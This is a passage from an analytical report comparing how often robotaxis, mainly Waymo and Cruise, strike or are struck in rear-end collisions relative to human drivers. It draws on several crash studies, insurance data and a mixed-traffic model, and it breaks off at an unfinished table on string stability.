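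This fits observers' reports that the cars stopped completely at stop signs and before turning right on red. Goodall found that a large portion of the cars were turning right when someone hit them, but SHRP 2 has no matching figure for human drivers.

An unexpected stop can also be sensible. Fortune (2015), drawing on the project director's account, reports that in July 2015 a Google car stopped at a green light to avoid blocking the junction, because traffic was backed up on the far side, and the car behind hit it. Two human drivers had stopped for the same queue. People in both vehicles reported minor injuries, but the damage to the Google car was slight.

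Goodall's split combines companies with very different records. He counts 37 of Waymo's 47 collisions as stopped collisions, and 20 of Cruise's 67. Dividing his counts by his rates gives about 4.5 million miles for Waymo and 1.5 million for Cruise, which allows a separate estimate for each.

| Struck from behind, per million miles (calculated) | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 8.2 | 2.2 |
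| Cruise | 13.0 | 30.6 |

Waymo's results fit Goodall's conclusion well, since other drivers hit its moving cars from behind at a lower rate than they hit human-driven cars in business areas. They hit Cruise's moving cars about 31 times per million miles, which does not fit the conclusion and is far above the urban interval's upper limit of 18.3. Sharp braking and San Francisco traffic both remain plausible causes of Cruise's high rate. NHTSA later linked unexpected braking to 10 Cruise crashes, in an investigation that began after these tests.

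A car that is stationary at impact may have braked hard a moment earlier. One that brakes from 15 m/s at 5 m/s² stops in three seconds. A driver two seconds behind who never looks up hits it half a second after it stops, so the company would report it as stopped. The distinction can be so fine that accounts of the August 2015 crash differ. FenderBender describes the Lexus as having stopped, while Favarò and colleagues list it as moving.

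Another weakness in the stopped rate is that SHRP 2 could miss very light impacts. It recorded a crash when the car's sensors registered an unusual movement or the driver pressed a button, and a gentle tap on a stationary car might lead to neither. A company with a safety driver aboard and a legal duty to report would be more likely to record the tap. In federal reports from 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues judged 14 percent of crashes serious enough for a possible police report when the automated car was stopped, compared with 43 percent when it was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. Missed taps would therefore lower the human rate mostly for stopped cars, which is where Goodall found the difference.

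Goodall tried sorting the crashes by severity to avoid such problems, but gave up. A scrape could count as serious if it broke an expensive sensor, and a crash that left the car undamaged could fall into the most severe class if someone had neck pain the next day.

Rates per mile also don't account for how long each car stood still. Suppose a test car on a congested street waits at lights for four minutes in every mile, and a human-driven car on a faster road waits for one. Per mile, the test car can be hit while stationary for four times as long. Limiting the human baseline to business areas removes some of this effect, but those areas include fast roads as well as crowded ones.

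To separate the causes, researchers would need each car's speed in the seconds before impact and the time it spent stopped, both for automated vehicles and for human drivers on the same streets. California will supply some of this data for automated vehicles. Regulations adopted in April 2026 require companies to report hard-braking events and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

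## Driverless robotaxis: how often they strike and are struck

Driverless robotaxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to count separately how often they hit the vehicle ahead and how often another driver hits them from behind. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, nearly 40 times what all of California's test fleets had covered by March 2020. Studies consistently find that robotaxis very seldom run into the vehicle ahead, but their results differ on whether other drivers rear-end robotaxis more often than human-driven cars, even when the studies cover almost the same cars and miles.

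### Injury crashes in 56.7 million miles

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers compared the injury crashes of the company's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same places. They counted a Waymo crash if anyone involved, inside or outside the robotaxi, reported an injury.

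The human benchmark combines police records with state mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, which the robotaxis did not use. Waymo describes two further adjustments on its safety data page. The researchers divide the human injury rate by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each county where the robotaxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

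The benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the second rate. Every rear-end collision between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so Kusano and colleagues split the human involvements equally between the two roles.

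| Rear-end collisions with a reported injury | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead | 0 | 17 | −100% |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car | 25 (0.44 per million miles) | 17 (0.30) | +45% (−12% to +125%) |
| Both | 25 | 35 | −28%, not significant |

Even allowing for chance, the robotaxis' true striking rate in the top row is unlikely to exceed 22 percent of the human rate, because the upper end of a 95 percent interval for zero observed crashes is about 3.7.

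The middle row is much less certain, because eight extra crashes could be due to chance and the interval includes no difference. But in Phoenix, where Waymo had driven more than half of its miles, others hit its cars at a rate 117 percent above the benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Testing several cities makes it more likely that one such result will appear by chance, though a rate more than double the benchmark is a large difference.

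According to the study's abstract, none of its 11 crash types showed a significant disadvantage for Waymo. This is correct because the study counts all rear-end collisions as one type, so the decrease in crashes where a Waymo car hit someone else offsets the increase in crashes where someone else hit a Waymo car.

### What the robotaxis were doing before the impact

Of the 25 Waymo cars in the middle row, 19 had stopped, were holding a steady speed or were braking at less than 3.5 m/s². The other six were braking harder than that.

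Drivers rarely brake that hard. In the 100-Car recordings, 95 percent of braking events peaked below 0.37 g, or about 3.6 m/s², so six cases in 25 is far more than ordinary driving would produce. This does not show a fault in the software, because hard braking also precedes many collisions between human drivers, and some of the six cars may have been braking for a pedestrian. If Waymo had avoided all six, the remaining 19 would still be about 10 percent above the benchmark. That calculation overstates how much of the excess hard braking explains, since the 17 expected crashes also include some in which a human driver braked hard.

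The braking rate also doesn't show whether the car had stopped in an unexpected place, as Goodall suspected cars in the Californian test fleets had done. A robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane for a passenger and one waiting at a red light both count among the 19.

Some of these crashes would have happened to any car in the same place. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report of a crash in Atlanta in September 2026. A robotaxi was stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane at 3:46 a.m. when a passenger car moved into the lane behind it and hit its rear. A passenger in the robotaxi alleged a moderate injury. Unless the robotaxi had only just stopped, its following distance and braking could have had little to do with the crash.

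### Crashes that people would report to the police

Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, and found a more favourable result for the struck cars. They counted crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Three researchers classified the crashes from the companies' written accounts. They accepted a classification when two agreed and settled the rest by discussion. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but towing did not, because a minor knock can break a sensor and leave a robotaxi unable to drive. A complaint of pain usually did not make a crash reportable if the person then left the scene. Crashes involving a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist went into separate categories, so a motorcyclist running into the back of a robotaxi would not be counted as a rear-end collision.

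The human benchmark was all police-reported crashes in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding those on freeways. Teoh and colleagues did not increase this count to cover unreported crashes, because they intended their judgement of the robotaxi crashes to account for them.

| Two-vehicle rear-end collisions | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
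|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead | 2 (0.04 per million miles) | 22 (0.43) | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car | 13 (0.26 per million miles) | 22 (0.43) | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Teoh and colleagues report in their abstract that Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was 40 percent lower, but they omit the uncertainty interval, which runs from a 65 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. The 40 percent figure is therefore a fair best estimate but not conclusive. The reduction in hitting the vehicle ahead is significant even though Waymo had only two such crashes, because human drivers would have had about 22.

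Four more rear-end collisions in the study involved three or more vehicles. Across all companies, automated vehicles were not the striking vehicle in any of the 20 reportable crashes of that size. Counting the four would therefore bring the number of crashes in which a Waymo car was struck to 17, but the study does not split human drivers' crashes of that size into striking and struck, so there is no human rate for comparison.

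An automated vehicle that is hit from behind may still be mainly responsible for the collision. The researchers reviewed 53 reportable rear-end collisions across all companies, with and without safety drivers, and thought the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. It was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53, so in at least four of the seven, another driver hit it from behind.

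The method may have excluded some crashes that were reportable. Teoh and colleagues classed 577 crashes as not reportable, but the federal files mention police involvement in 16 percent of them, or about 92. Adding the crashes with police involvement from the reportable and possibly reportable groups gives roughly 180, more than the 159 crashes in those two groups combined. If the count of struck Waymo cars were too low by the same proportion, the ratio would be about 0.68 instead of 0.60. However, police involvement does not always lead to a crash report, and people may be quicker to call the police about a car with no driver.

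The federal road safety agency has done a similar analysis. According to Teoh and colleagues, Wiacek and colleagues (2026) sorted the accounts by crash type using the agency's standard categories. They had nearly 50 percent more incidents than Teoh and colleagues, up to June 2025, and their results for crash types were consistent. They did not judge which crashes people would have reported to the police, so their results cannot show which rate is right.

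### Why the two studies disagree about struck cars

| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Police-reportable, with or without injury |
| Allowance for unreported human crashes | Raises the human rate | Leaves minor robotaxi crashes out |
| Human benchmark area | Weighted to where Waymo drives | Whole urban area |
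| Rate ratio for struck cars | 1.45 (0.88–2.25) | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The two intervals overlap between 0.88 and 1.03, so both studies are compatible with robotaxis being hit about as often as other cars. But the best estimates are far apart, even though the studies cover nearly the same fleet.

Most of the difference probably comes from light crashes with minor injuries. Kusano and colleagues found 25 injury crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car. Their study covered 6.7 million more miles than Teoh and colleagues' study, which would account for about three of those crashes, leaving 22. But Teoh and colleagues counted at most 17 struck Waymo cars, whether or not anyone was injured. They must have excluded at least five of the injury crashes, and probably many more, because only about a third of the Waymo crashes they counted, of any type, involved a known or possible injury. Across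 all companies, they judged 31 of 56 minor-injury crashes not reportable.

The comparison then depends on how often human drivers fail to report similar collisions. Kusano and colleagues assume that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, an average that includes serious ones. If the figure for light rear-end collisions were 54 percent, the human rate would be 0.44 per million miles and the 45 percent excess would disappear. That is plausible for sore necks, since a driver whose neck hurts the next morning may tell nobody, while a company with a legal duty to report will record the complaint. Nobody has measured how many light rear-end collisions go unreported.

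Both results could also be right. Other drivers may hit robotaxis hard enough to warrant a police report somewhat less often than they do other cars, while more of the lighter impacts on robotaxis lead to a recorded injury.

#### Different streets

The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes from the figures that Waymo now publishes gives human injury rates that can be set beside those of Teoh and colleagues:

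| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark, allowance removed | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks are almost equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high because it is based on the dense city streets where the robotaxis drive, while the other includes Oakland and surrounding areas. A higher benchmark makes the robotaxis look better, so this difference should have favoured Waymo in the study by Kusano and colleagues. It cannot explain why their result for struck cars is the worse of the two for Waymo. With a benchmark fitted to the same streets, Teoh and colleagues would probably have found a ratio below 0.60.

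Almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' reportable crashes. Slow city streets have more signals and queues, so a car there is more likely, per mile, to be stopped in front of an inattentive driver.

#### Stopping for passengers

Robotaxis also stop for reasons that private cars seldom do, such as picking up passengers. Waymo excludes collisions with robotaxis parked in valid spaces, as police data do for other parked cars, but counts collisions with robotaxis stopped in the road. Human taxis and ride-hailing cars would therefore make a better benchmark than drivers in general. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and miles for these vehicles across a wide range of outcomes.

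This probably raises the struck rate in both studies, so it does little to explain why they disagree. But some of a robotaxi's risk of being hit may come from working as a taxi, whether a person or software is driving.

#### Empty cars

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to be hurt. This matters most when another vehicle hits it from behind, because the people in the struck car are often the ones who complain of neck pain.

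In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of occupied and empty robotaxis, using more serious driverless crashes of all types from every company. Somebody was injured in 44 percent of the crashes with people in the robotaxi and 14 percent of those with an empty one. Overall, the share was 28 percent, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of that gap in severity.

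If the same pattern held for struck Waymo cars, having someone in every car would multiply injury crashes by about 1.6 and raise the ratio from Kusano and colleagues from 1.45 to about 2.3. This correction is crude because it uses crashes of every type, and a robotaxi with a passenger may drive on different roads and at different hours from an empty one. Empty cars probably also reduced the count in the study by Teoh and colleagues, since injuries were one of the things that made a crash reportable. Unreported human injuries, by contrast, make Waymo look worse mainly in the study by Kusano and colleagues.

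### Counting every contact

Other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 2.54 times per million miles, counting even light contacts that hurt no one. Whether that is high or low depends on the rate for human-driven cars.

Teoh and colleagues give a police-reported rate of 0.43 two-vehicle collisions per million miles. Waymo cites a NHTSA estimate that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage go unreported, and dividing 0.43 by 0.4 to adjust for this gives about 1.09. By this measure, drivers hit robotaxis 2.3 times as often as they hit other cars. Goodall used camera and sensor data from the SHRP 2 study to calculate a higher rate of 3.6 per million miles for all roads. By that measure, drivers hit robotaxis about 30 percent less often than they hit other cars.

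Neither benchmark fits well. The police-based figure depends on estimates of what drivers fail to report, and hardly anyone remembers or mentions a touch that leaves no mark. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. For two cars of equal weight, that means a closing speed below 2 mph. The SHRP 2 figure includes more of these touches, but it covers country roads as well as cities and was recorded before most cars had automatic braking. Goodall's human rate for business and industrial areas was 7.6.

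Goodall found that drivers hit Waymo's test cars from behind 10.4 times per million miles between 2014 and 2020, about four times the driverless rate. The cities differ and the test cars had safety drivers, but this change over time is easier to interpret because both counts include minor contacts that a company had to report.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo updates its comparison as new federal reports come in. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) dates the latest release to late September 2026. That release covers nearly five times as many miles as the study by Kusano and colleagues and uses the same kind of benchmark. The last column is half the expected number, which is how many Waymo cars would be struck if they were hit as often as human-driven ones.

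| Rear-end collisions, 271.3 million miles | Waymo, both roles | Expected, both roles | Difference | Expected struck cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 88 | 169 | −48% | about 85 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 34 | 57 | −41% | about 29 |

Waymo marks both reductions as statistically significant. The page does not separate crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle from those in which it was struck, but its totals give an upper limit on how often the robotaxis were struck. If a Waymo car was the struck vehicle in all 88 injury crashes, the rate was 4 percent above the human rate. Any crash in which a Waymo car was the striking vehicle would lower that figure. Allowing for chance, the upper limit ranges from about 16 percent below the human rate to 28 percent above it.

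This is much lower than the 45 percent excess in the earlier study. Subtracting that study's crashes leaves 63 in the next 215 million miles, or at most 0.29 struck cars per million miles, down from 0.44. Human drivers would have hit about 67 human-driven cars over the same distance.

Several things besides better driving by the robotaxis could have produced the drop. More of the cars behind them now have automatic emergency braking. Phoenix, where the excess was largest, has fallen from 56 percent of Waymo's miles at the end of 2024 to 34 percent. The benchmark and the classification of older crashes may also have changed between the two releases. The looser federal reporting rules of June 2025 should affect injury counts less than counts of light taps, since Waymo says it must still report every crash with an alleged injury.

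Airbag deployments are a useful check because they do not depend on who was inside the robotaxi or willing to complain. If all 34 of these crashes were hits from behind, the robotaxis' struck rate would be 19 percent above the human rate, a difference well within the range of chance. The location of the deployed airbags is also consistent with other vehicles running into the robotaxis. An airbag deployed in the Waymo car in about one in six of its airbag crashes, while in the human benchmark one deployed in the driver's own car in about two-thirds. In a rear-end collision, the airbags most likely to deploy are the frontal ones in the striking car.

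Rear-end collisions make up about 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 percent of the human benchmark's, based on calculations from the same release. Slashdot's *Human Drivers Keep Rear-Ending Waymos*, a summary of an Ars Technica article from 2024, reports a higher share in an earlier tally, with a human driver hitting the robotaxi from behind in 16 of the 23 most serious Waymo crashes. As with the early test fleets, these shares are high mostly because Waymo has very few crashes of other kinds. At junctions, for example, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404.

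### Insurance claims

Insurance records avoid both the police and the companies' federal reports. Waymo describes two studies by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, that compared liability claims:

| Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | All drivers | −76% | None at all |
| 25 million | All drivers | −88% | −92% |
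| 25 million | Cars of model years 2018 to 2021 | −86% | −90% |

Liability claims are claims by other people against the robotaxi's insurance. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary car usually takes the blame, and the claim goes to that driver's insurer. Liability claims therefore support the finding that robotaxis seldom hit the vehicle ahead, but they leave out most collisions in which someone hits a robotaxi.

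The low total of liability claims is slight, indirect evidence that robotaxis do not often stop so abruptly that insurers hold them responsible, since some of those cases would appear in the total. It would be better to compare the claims Waymo makes against drivers who hit its cars with the claims made by owners of other cars on the same streets. Waymo does not publish information on fault, which it calls a legal determination.

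### Other robotaxi companies

Companies other than Waymo publish too few miles for good crash rates, so most of what is known about them comes from comparing different types of crashes. Jang did this with the federal files for every company from 2021 to 2024, dividing the number of crashes in which a vehicle struck another by the number in which it was struck. Police records show a ratio of 1 for human drivers. For driverless vehicles it was 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23, so they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. The crashes counted involved at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment.

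Without Waymo, the largest operator, the ratio was 0.143. The interval was wide (0.00 to 0.45) because the other operators had few crashes, but it excluded 1, so the low striking rate does not seem to be unique to Waymo.

A low ratio can come from seldom hitting others or from being hit often, and Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could distort it in this way. Jang found no sign of this distortion in how the automated vehicles were moving in rear-end collisions, where 52 percent of them were stationary at impact, compared with 65 percent of human-driven vehicles in the same position. But this check does not rule out the distortion, because sharp braking would produce a smaller stationary share. As Goodall reasoned, a vehicle that brakes too sharply is likely to be hit while it is still slowing down.

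Jang's paper also shows that the federal files are easy to misread. Waymo reports its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise reported a remote one, so selecting only crashes with no operator yields 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because fleets tow any car that cannot continue by itself. A tow truck removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Jang therefore repeated the analysis with several definitions of which crashes to count, and the ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150.

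The companies' accounts may understate how often their vehicles struck another vehicle. Jang used a language model to code each account and compared the results with the damage locations, which the company had entered separately. Based on the damage, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, and the model coded only seven of those the same way. In some of the other 19, another car may have reversed into the front of a stationary robotaxi. But Teoh and colleagues also relied on the accounts to decide who had hit whom, so their count of two for Waymo could be somewhat low. Jang's ratio is based on the damage locations instead.

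Cruise is the only other company with a substantial record of driverless crashes in those years, and it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Rear-end collisions made up seven of its 41 reportable driverless crashes (17 percent), compared with 19 of Waymo's 64 (30 percent). Cruise had larger shares of side-on and reversing crashes. Its overall crash rate, however, was much higher. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counts all reported crashes in San Francisco and gives rates per million miles of 14.1 for Waymo's driverless pilot, 58.6 for Cruise's pilot and 63.9 for Cruise's later service. These rates come from about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. If Cruise's reportable crashes were also about four times as frequent as Waymo's, its rear-end rate would have been more than twice as high.

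Federal files list 53 contacts involving Zoox vehicles on public roads through the end of 2024, with and without safety drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged ten of them possibly reportable, and a Zoox vehicle was the striking vehicle in one case. NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking by Zoox vehicles shows that the company had significant rear-end collisions, but outsiders can't tell how often they happened without mileage data.

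Neither study covers Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, after their data ended. Tesla's driver-assistance figures can't be used instead, because a human supervises those cars and can brake or accelerate to prevent a collision.

### When the robotaxi hits the vehicle ahead

The few crashes in which a driverless car struck another vehicle seem to have more to do with misjudging an unusual vehicle than with following too closely. In March 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Cruise said the car had detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section instead of the rear section directly ahead, so the car braked too late when the bus stopped. Cruise changed the software and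 recalled 300 vehicles.

Teoh and colleagues count three reportable rear-end collisions, across all companies, in which an automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. Two involved driverless Waymo cars, and the third may be this crash.

A Waymo recall in early 2024 had a similar cause. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle across two lanes. The software had predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it appeared to be heading. The robotaxis hit a vehicle travelling ahead of them, but these were not strictly rear-end collisions because the pickup was facing backwards.

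A distance rule such as RSS depends on the car knowing how fast the vehicle ahead is moving and in which direction. In both cases the software got this wrong. A longer gap would have given it more time to correct the mistake, but a better prediction would have removed the danger at any normal gap. Both companies recalled the software for the whole fleet, which can't be done for human drivers who make the same error.

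### Freeways

Nearly all of this evidence comes from city streets. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study, and Waymo still leaves them out because its freeway mileage is limited. For human drivers in the same areas, 22 percent of police-reported crash involvements happened on interstates and freeways.

The results may not carry over to interstates and similar roads. In the SHRP 2 recordings, other drivers rear-ended participants 1.5 times per million miles there, less than half the rate for all roads, because traffic seldom stops. When it does stop, the difference in speed between vehicles is much greater. A robotaxi that brakes needlessly at 30 m/s exposes its passengers to a far more violent impact than one that does so at 10 m/s.

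It will also take a long time to find out whether drivers hit robotaxis less often than human-driven cars on freeways. If they hit robotaxis 30 percent less often, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take enough miles for about 43 such collisions to be expected at the human-driven rate. That is about 280 million freeway miles if injury collisions from behind are half as frequent per mile on freeways as on Waymo's city streets, slightly more than Waymo's entire driverless total up to June 2026. A reduction in how often robotaxis hit the vehicle ahead could be shown much sooner if they did so as rarely on freeways as Waymo's cars do in cities. If they had no such crashes, it would take only enough miles for about four to be expected at the human-driven rate, or roughly 25 million.

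## What changes as the share of automated vehicles grows

Robotaxis are still too few to have changed the number of rear-end collisions in any city. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles and people drove 222 billion, so Waymo's share of miles was 0.02 percent. In 2024, its share was about 0.1 percent in both the Phoenix and San Francisco urban areas.

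The share is higher where the cars concentrate. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025) puts all driving in the city at about 9.5 million miles a day, or 3.5 billion a year. According to the news site EVMagz, Waymo had driven 29.9 million driverless miles in San Francisco by June 2025. A year later, Waymo gave a total of 82.4 million for the Bay Area. If all of the extra 52.5 million miles were inside the city, they made up about 1.5 percent of its traffic. The true figure is lower, because the later total includes neighbouring towns. Across California, the 33.3 million miles that Hubbard reports for the third quarter of 2026 come to about 0.04 percent of traffic, based on the state's 326 billion miles for 2024 in the *Highway Statistics Series*.

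The effect of even a 1.5 percent share of automated vehicles would be hard to detect in a city's crash records. On the more favourable of the estimates below, it would prevent about 2 percent of rear-end collisions. If rear-end collisions make up the same share of all collisions in San Francisco as they do nationally, that is fewer than 20 of the roughly 3,300 collisions SFCTA lists each year. By comparison, the total rose by 90 from 2023 to 2024.

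### A simple model of mixed traffic

A simple model gives an idea of what a larger share would do. Suppose automated vehicles make up a share p of traffic and mix at random with human-driven ones. The risk of a rear-end collision then depends on who is driving the vehicle behind and who is driving the one ahead:

| Vehicle behind | Vehicle ahead | How common the pairing is | Collision rate (human behind human = 1) |
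|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | Human-driven | (1 − p)² | 1 |
| Human-driven | Automated | p(1 − p) | k |
| Automated | Either | p | s |

Here k is the rate at which other drivers hit automated vehicles from behind, divided by the rate for human-driven ones, and s is the same ratio for hitting the vehicle ahead. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives the number of rear-end collisions relative to traffic with no automated vehicles:

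(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)k + ps

The police-reportable crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues give k = 0.60 and s = 0.09. With a 10 percent share of automated vehicles, the formula gives 0.81 + 0.054 + 0.009 = 0.873, which is about 13 percent fewer collisions. The injury crashes that Kusano and colleagues counted up to January 2025 give k = 1.45 and s = 0, which reduces collisions by about 6 percent at the same share.

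Waymo's latest injury totals give a k + s of about 1.04 but do not separate the two roles. The last column of the next table assigns all of these collisions to k, but moving some to s would change the results very little.

| Automated share | Police-reportable, to December 2024 (k = 0.60, s = 0.09) | Injury, to January 2025 (k = 1.45, s = 0) | Injury, to June 2026 (k = 1.04, s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
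| 1% | −1.3% | −0.6% | −1.0% |
| 10% | −13% | −6% | −10% |
| 25% | −30% | −17% | −24% |
| 50% | −56% | −39% | −49% |

The columns cover different kinds of collision, so it would be wrong to average them.

When p is small, the reduction is close to p × (2 − k − s), so the total falls only if k + s is below 2. A human-driven car contributes one unit of risk by hitting others and one by being hit, and an automated car that replaces it contributes s and k instead. A robotaxi that never hit anyone could therefore be hit almost twice as often as other cars without raising the total. In the first example, about 9 percentage points of the 13 percent reduction come from automated vehicles seldom hitting the car ahead, and less than 4 come from other drivers hitting them less often.

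The result from the earlier injury study is uncertain enough that the true effect could be the opposite. If k and s were both at the upper ends of the study's intervals, 2.25 and about 0.22, a 10 percent share would raise the number of collisions by 3 or 4 percent. The two ratios are unlikely to both be that high, and in Waymo's newer figures, k + s is at most about 1.28 after allowing for chance.

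### What the model leaves out

Robotaxis gather in the same districts and wait for passengers at the same airports, so they do not mix randomly with other traffic. Suppose that 10 percent of vehicles are automated, but half of the vehicles behind them are automated too. Fewer people then follow robotaxis, which helps if people hit robotaxis more often than other cars and hurts if they hit them less often. Compared with random mixing, the reduction falls from 13 percent to 11 with the police-reportable ratios and rises from 6 percent to 8 with the earlier injury ratios.

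The model also keeps k and s fixed, though both could change. Drivers may get used to robotaxis, more of the cars behind them will have automatic braking, and the software changes every few months. Hubbard reports that Waymo's rate of collisions of every kind in California, counting any contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters the state regulator has published in this format. Both ratios come from one company, and a less careful company could have a higher s.

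The most doubtful assumption is that total traffic stays the same. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their benefit to the population if they add to traffic. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second.

| Effect of a 10 percent automated share | Police-reportable (k = 0.60, s = 0.09) | Injury (k = 1.45, s = 0) |
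|---|---|---|
| Total traffic unchanged | −13% | −6% |
| Each trip replaces a private car trip, and 47.9% of robotaxi miles are empty | −8% | −1% |
| All robotaxi miles are extra traffic | −3% | +5% |

The bottom row would apply if every passenger had otherwise walked or taken a bus. The middle row is too pessimistic for trips that replace an Uber or a taxi, which also travels empty between fares. Both rows leave out any increase in the crash rate per mile from extra traffic, although drivers on busier roads spend more time behind another car.

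### What simulations can show

Researchers use traffic simulations to study shares of automated vehicles that no city has reached. They give each simulated vehicle a rule for following and changing lanes, run the traffic many times, and count conflicts, meaning moments when two vehicles come dangerously close. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026), which studies an attack on the radio links between vehicles, uses a typical definition, counting a rear-end conflict when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds while the follower is closing at more than 2 m/s.

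The rules chosen for a simulation can determine its result before it runs. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the leader slows to 21 m/s at 3 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay. With a human driver's delay of 1.5 seconds, the closing speed reaches 4.5 m/s, and the simulation records a conflict if the initial time gap was under 0.56 seconds. With an automated vehicle's delay of 0.5 seconds, the closing speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s, so the simulation records no conflict at any gap, even one so short that the cars touch. Replacing a human driver with an automated vehicle in this simulation can therefore only lower the number of conflicts.

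The gap assumed for human drivers matters just as much. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* cites a mean gap of 1.42 seconds on highways, with about one driver in 40 at half a second or less. If every simulated person follows at 1.42 seconds, the example produces no conflicts among humans either, so automated vehicles cannot reduce them. With a realistic spread of gaps, about three drivers in 100 would be close enough for a conflict.

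The gap that automated vehicles keep mostly affects the drivers behind them. In the earlier three-car example, a tailgater didn't have to brake nearly as hard when the automated car kept a longer gap. Studies that assume short gaps will therefore tend to find more road capacity and less protection for following drivers than studies that assume long gaps.

Alhuraish and colleagues also point out that the common simulators SUMO, VISSIM and AIMSUN take their lane-changing rules from studies of human drivers merging in front of other humans. Drivers merge about 2 m closer to Waymo's cars, so simulations with the standard rules will understate how many close merges automated vehicles face.

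Counts of conflicts are also a poor substitute for counts of crashes. In the 100-Car study, very few rear-end events ended in contact, and those that did differed from the rest mainly in how long the driver had looked away. But most simulated drivers never look away, so automated vehicles could halve the number of simulated conflicts without preventing the ones that lead to crashes.

A driving simulator avoids part of this problem by putting real people at the wheel. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants spent less time at short gaps as automated trucks became more common, but their rate of rear-end conflicts showed no detectable change, staying between 2.9 and 3.4 per 100 km at every share. The analysis used 113 conflicts from 39 of the 63 drivers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

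Road design seemed to matter more. Conflicts were least frequent, at 1.5 per 100 km, with the longest lane reserved for automated vehicles, and most frequent, at 4.9 per 100 km, when the reserved lane ran through the stretch where vehicles weave between an entrance and an exit. Chance could explain this difference too, and Chen and colleagues call it a hypothesis to test.

### How braking grows or fades along a line of cars

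The model counts only the vehicle directly behind an automated one, but a driver's braking can affect cars much farther back. If each driver in a line reacts a little late, each has to brake a little harder than the one in front, and a slight slowdown at the front can become a complete stop twenty cars back. Engineers call a line of cars string unstable when changes in speed grow as they pass backwards, and string stable when those changes shrink.

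The simple cruise controller described earlier, with its constants k₁ and k₂ (unrelated to the k in the mixed-traffic model), shows how the time gap decides this. If the car responds without delay, a line of identical cars is string stable when

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

where h is the time gap. With the earlier values, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5, the gap must be at least 1.53 seconds. The next table gives the result when the first car's speed rises and falls by 1 m/s every 24 seconds.

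| Time gap | Change in speed, 10 cars back | Change in speed, 20 cars back |
|---|---|---|
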